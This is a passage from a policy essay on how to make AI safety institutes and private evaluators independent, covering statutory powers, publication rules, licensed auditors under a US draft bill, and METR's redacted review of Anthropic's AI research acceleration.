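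Access would change most, since a developer that needs permission to release a model can't easily turn the testers away. But a regulator that can block a release may not be able to have a head protected from removal, because *Trump v. Slaughter* probably leaves room to protect the head of a testing body only if the body has no such powers. Congress could keep both advantages by giving the testing to a centre that has a protected head and reports in public, and the power to block releases to a separate regulator that acts on the reports.

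### British calls for statutory powers

Peter Kyle's abandoned plan of November 2024 would have changed two features of the British institute. Binding commitments would have improved its access to models, and arm's-length status would have separated it from ministers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, argued in 2024 that the institute needed legal powers to examine models, and in November 2026 a Commons committee warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access or action.

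Ministers have answered that cooperation works. On 3 December 2026 Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, told an MP that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment", as UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) records. The institute did test most of these models before deployment that autumn, but not Mythos 5.1.

Giving the institute the power to demand models from developers would not change its arrangements for appointments, funding and publication. Britain's law on statistics, under which an independent board reports to Parliament, is a template for changing them. Copying it would also free the institute's head from the rule that civil servants answer a parliamentary committee's questions on behalf of their minister.

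### Statute or closeness

People who want a statute and some distance from ministers can point to how easily both institutes were changed. Kyle renamed the British one in a speech, Andy Burnham moved it to another ministry, and American officials replaced one director within days. A statute would at least make such changes slower and more public. The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve shows how long a good law can delay a dismissal.

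Supporters of close ties to government argue that an institute is useful only if ministers listen to it and security agencies share secrets with it. Events in autumn 2026 are good evidence for this view. A minister lobbied to restore the British institute's early access, and the prime minister read aloud parts of a warning from its directors. The same warning might have had less effect if it had come from a body further from government.

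The American record weakens this argument. CAISI sits in the department that took Anthropic's models offline, yet its work seems to have had little influence on that decision. It later moved closer to the White House but did not regain its freedom to publish on American models. Being close to power gave the British institute influence because the people in power wanted its advice, and that could change under a new prime minister.

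The disagreement rests on the assumption that a body at a distance from government can't handle secrets, which is doubtful in Britain. The Office for Budget Responsibility judges the government's tax and spending plans. A 2011 act gives it a right to the information it needs, and the chancellor needs a Commons committee's consent to appoint or dismiss its chair. It sees the budget before the public does and still publishes forecasts that the Treasury dislikes. However, in November 2025 it accidentally put its forecast online before the chancellor had delivered the budget, and its chair resigned within days.

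The Intelligence and Security Committee, the group of parliamentarians that oversees Britain's spies, may be a closer model, because weapons secrets are more dangerous to publish than a budget. The prime minister can cut sensitive material from its reports, but by law each report must indicate whether anything is missing. An AI safety institute could work under that rule while staying in the Cabinet Office, so it would keep its access to ministers and agencies. The public would know when someone had removed part of a finding.

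Whether a body sits inside a ministry and who controls its publications are therefore separate choices. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics is part of a ministry, and its jobs figures still come out on time. If a government will make only one change, a rule on publication would probably protect an institute's findings better than moving the institute to arm's length from ministers, which could leave them free to decide which reports appear.

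### Licensing private evaluators

A different proposal would move the testing from government to private organisations licensed by the state. Section 112 of the Great American AI Act draft is the most detailed version. Every developer with a leading model and more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" (IVO) to check its safety practices twice a year. The IVO could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, and would report to CAISI's director.

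The draft has some strong protections. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding. Its report must describe any limit the developer placed on its access. CAISI's director could order an extra audit to reproduce earlier findings, much like the repeat checks in Gujarat. An IVO could also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe.

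But the developer would choose its own IVO, as the plants in Gujarat used to choose their auditors. Licensing would not remove the sponsor either. The commerce secretary can replace CAISI's director, who must revoke a licence on any finding that an IVO "is not able to verify" that risks are under control. An administration that disliked an IVO's reports could seek such a finding.

The nearest thing to a working trial is METR, the non-profit that AISI approached about reviewing its accident in July 2026. METR has published unwelcome findings before. In May 2026 it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of automating AI research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to show much about the overall risk.

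Anthropic responded by giving METR more access. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked inside the company to estimate how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR staff had company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also states that evaluators shouldn't hold the company's shares.

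METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate it had managed between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

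METR's legal position had improved by then. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let the company veto the whole review, and Anthropic cut nothing. Under the newer terms, METR had an explicit right to disclose that redactions had happened, and the company cut most of the key evidence. The likely reason is that an evaluator with more access sees more that the company wants to hide. The older review drew only on a written report, while the newer one drew on internal data. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with four developers, found no important redactions beyond those it noted.

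Inside access was still useful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could also compare the public and private versions of that risk report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. In private, its central estimate was just under double, and it thought a higher figure plausible. Someone reading only the public version would not have known how close the estimate was to a doubling.

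### Parliament asks for the missing pages

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR report or an explanation of each redaction, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

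Anthropic has a reasonable case against publication. If the missing pages explain how to speed up AI research, printing them would intensify the race that METR's report warns about. That argument doesn't explain why a committee couldn't read them in private, which was Byrne's point. The company may fear a leak, and British MPs have limited means of forcing an American company to hand over documents it keeps in California.

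The episode shows both a strength and a weakness of private evaluators. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to tell readers how much was missing, and CAISI has no comparable right. But the company under examination decided what the public could see, and nobody in Britain could overrule it. Voters can vote out a minister who hides a report, but they have no such power over a developer.

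The licensing scheme in the Great American AI Act draft would fix only part of this. CAISI's director could read an unredacted audit on request, but the reports would be exempt from the freedom of information law, and the public would get periodic summaries of findings across companies. METR currently publishes a long report about one named developer. If licensed audits replaced such reviews, the public could learn less even though the government would learn more.

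In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) makes a more basic objection to relying on auditors. She argues that auditing makes sense once a field has settled methods, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can certify accounts in private because outsiders know roughly what the auditor checked, but an AI evaluator is often inventing the test, so other scientists need to see the evidence to judge the test.

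### Where the older bodies are a poor guide

The most obvious difference is that AI has far fewer firms. Duflo and colleagues could assign auditors at random because Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many audit firms. With about five leading developers and few competent evaluators, random assignment would soon send the same evaluators back to the same developer. Pooling the developers' fees and having a public body choose the evaluator would still help, because neither step requires many developers or evaluators.

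For nearly every institute, the developers are also foreign companies. Statistical offices and bank supervisors deal mostly with organisations on their own territory, whereas a British law would be hard to apply to an unreleased model on an American server. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but the pressure this put on developers would depend on how much the British market was worth to them.

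In the earlier access arithmetic, a developer that could refuse without penalty submitted a model only if the chance of a bad report was under 25 per cent. If refusing cost it 6 in lost British sales, the threshold would rise to 40 per cent, and the institute would catch about one in six of the bad models instead of one in sixteen. A larger market would allow a bigger penalty, and a small country could achieve the same by acting with others, as EU members do.

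Even a large penalty might fail if the developer's own government objected, as the White House reportedly did in September 2026. A company under a British duty to hand over a model and an American order to keep it in the United States would have to break one of them. The record of central banks and research councils doesn't help with that problem, so governments would have to resolve it by agreement.

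Secrecy limits who can act as guardian. Argentina's false inflation figures came to light because anyone could check prices in a shop, but only people with security clearance can check a test about biological weapons. A guardian for an AI safety institute would therefore need cleared members, probably people its own government had vetted. This has worked to some extent for the Intelligence and Security Committee, though the prime minister has a say in who joins it.

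The hardest difference to overcome is that other scientists often can't repeat the findings. METR's central estimate was a rate of improvement 1.9 times the earlier one, but other choices of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. A reader would normally redo the calculation to resolve such differences, but the redactions prevent that here. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, told reporters in October that repeatable tests matter as well as access.

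Outsiders could check some of this evidence later. The Great American AI Act draft would require developers and IVOs to keep unredacted audits and supporting material for at least five years. Commercial secrets in AI age quickly, and most of what Anthropic removed in 2026 will probably be of little use to a competitor by 2031. A rule that opened those files after a few years, except for material about weapons, would let outsiders see whether the evaluators were right. This would come too late to stop a dangerous release, but evaluators would know from the start that their work was going to be checked.
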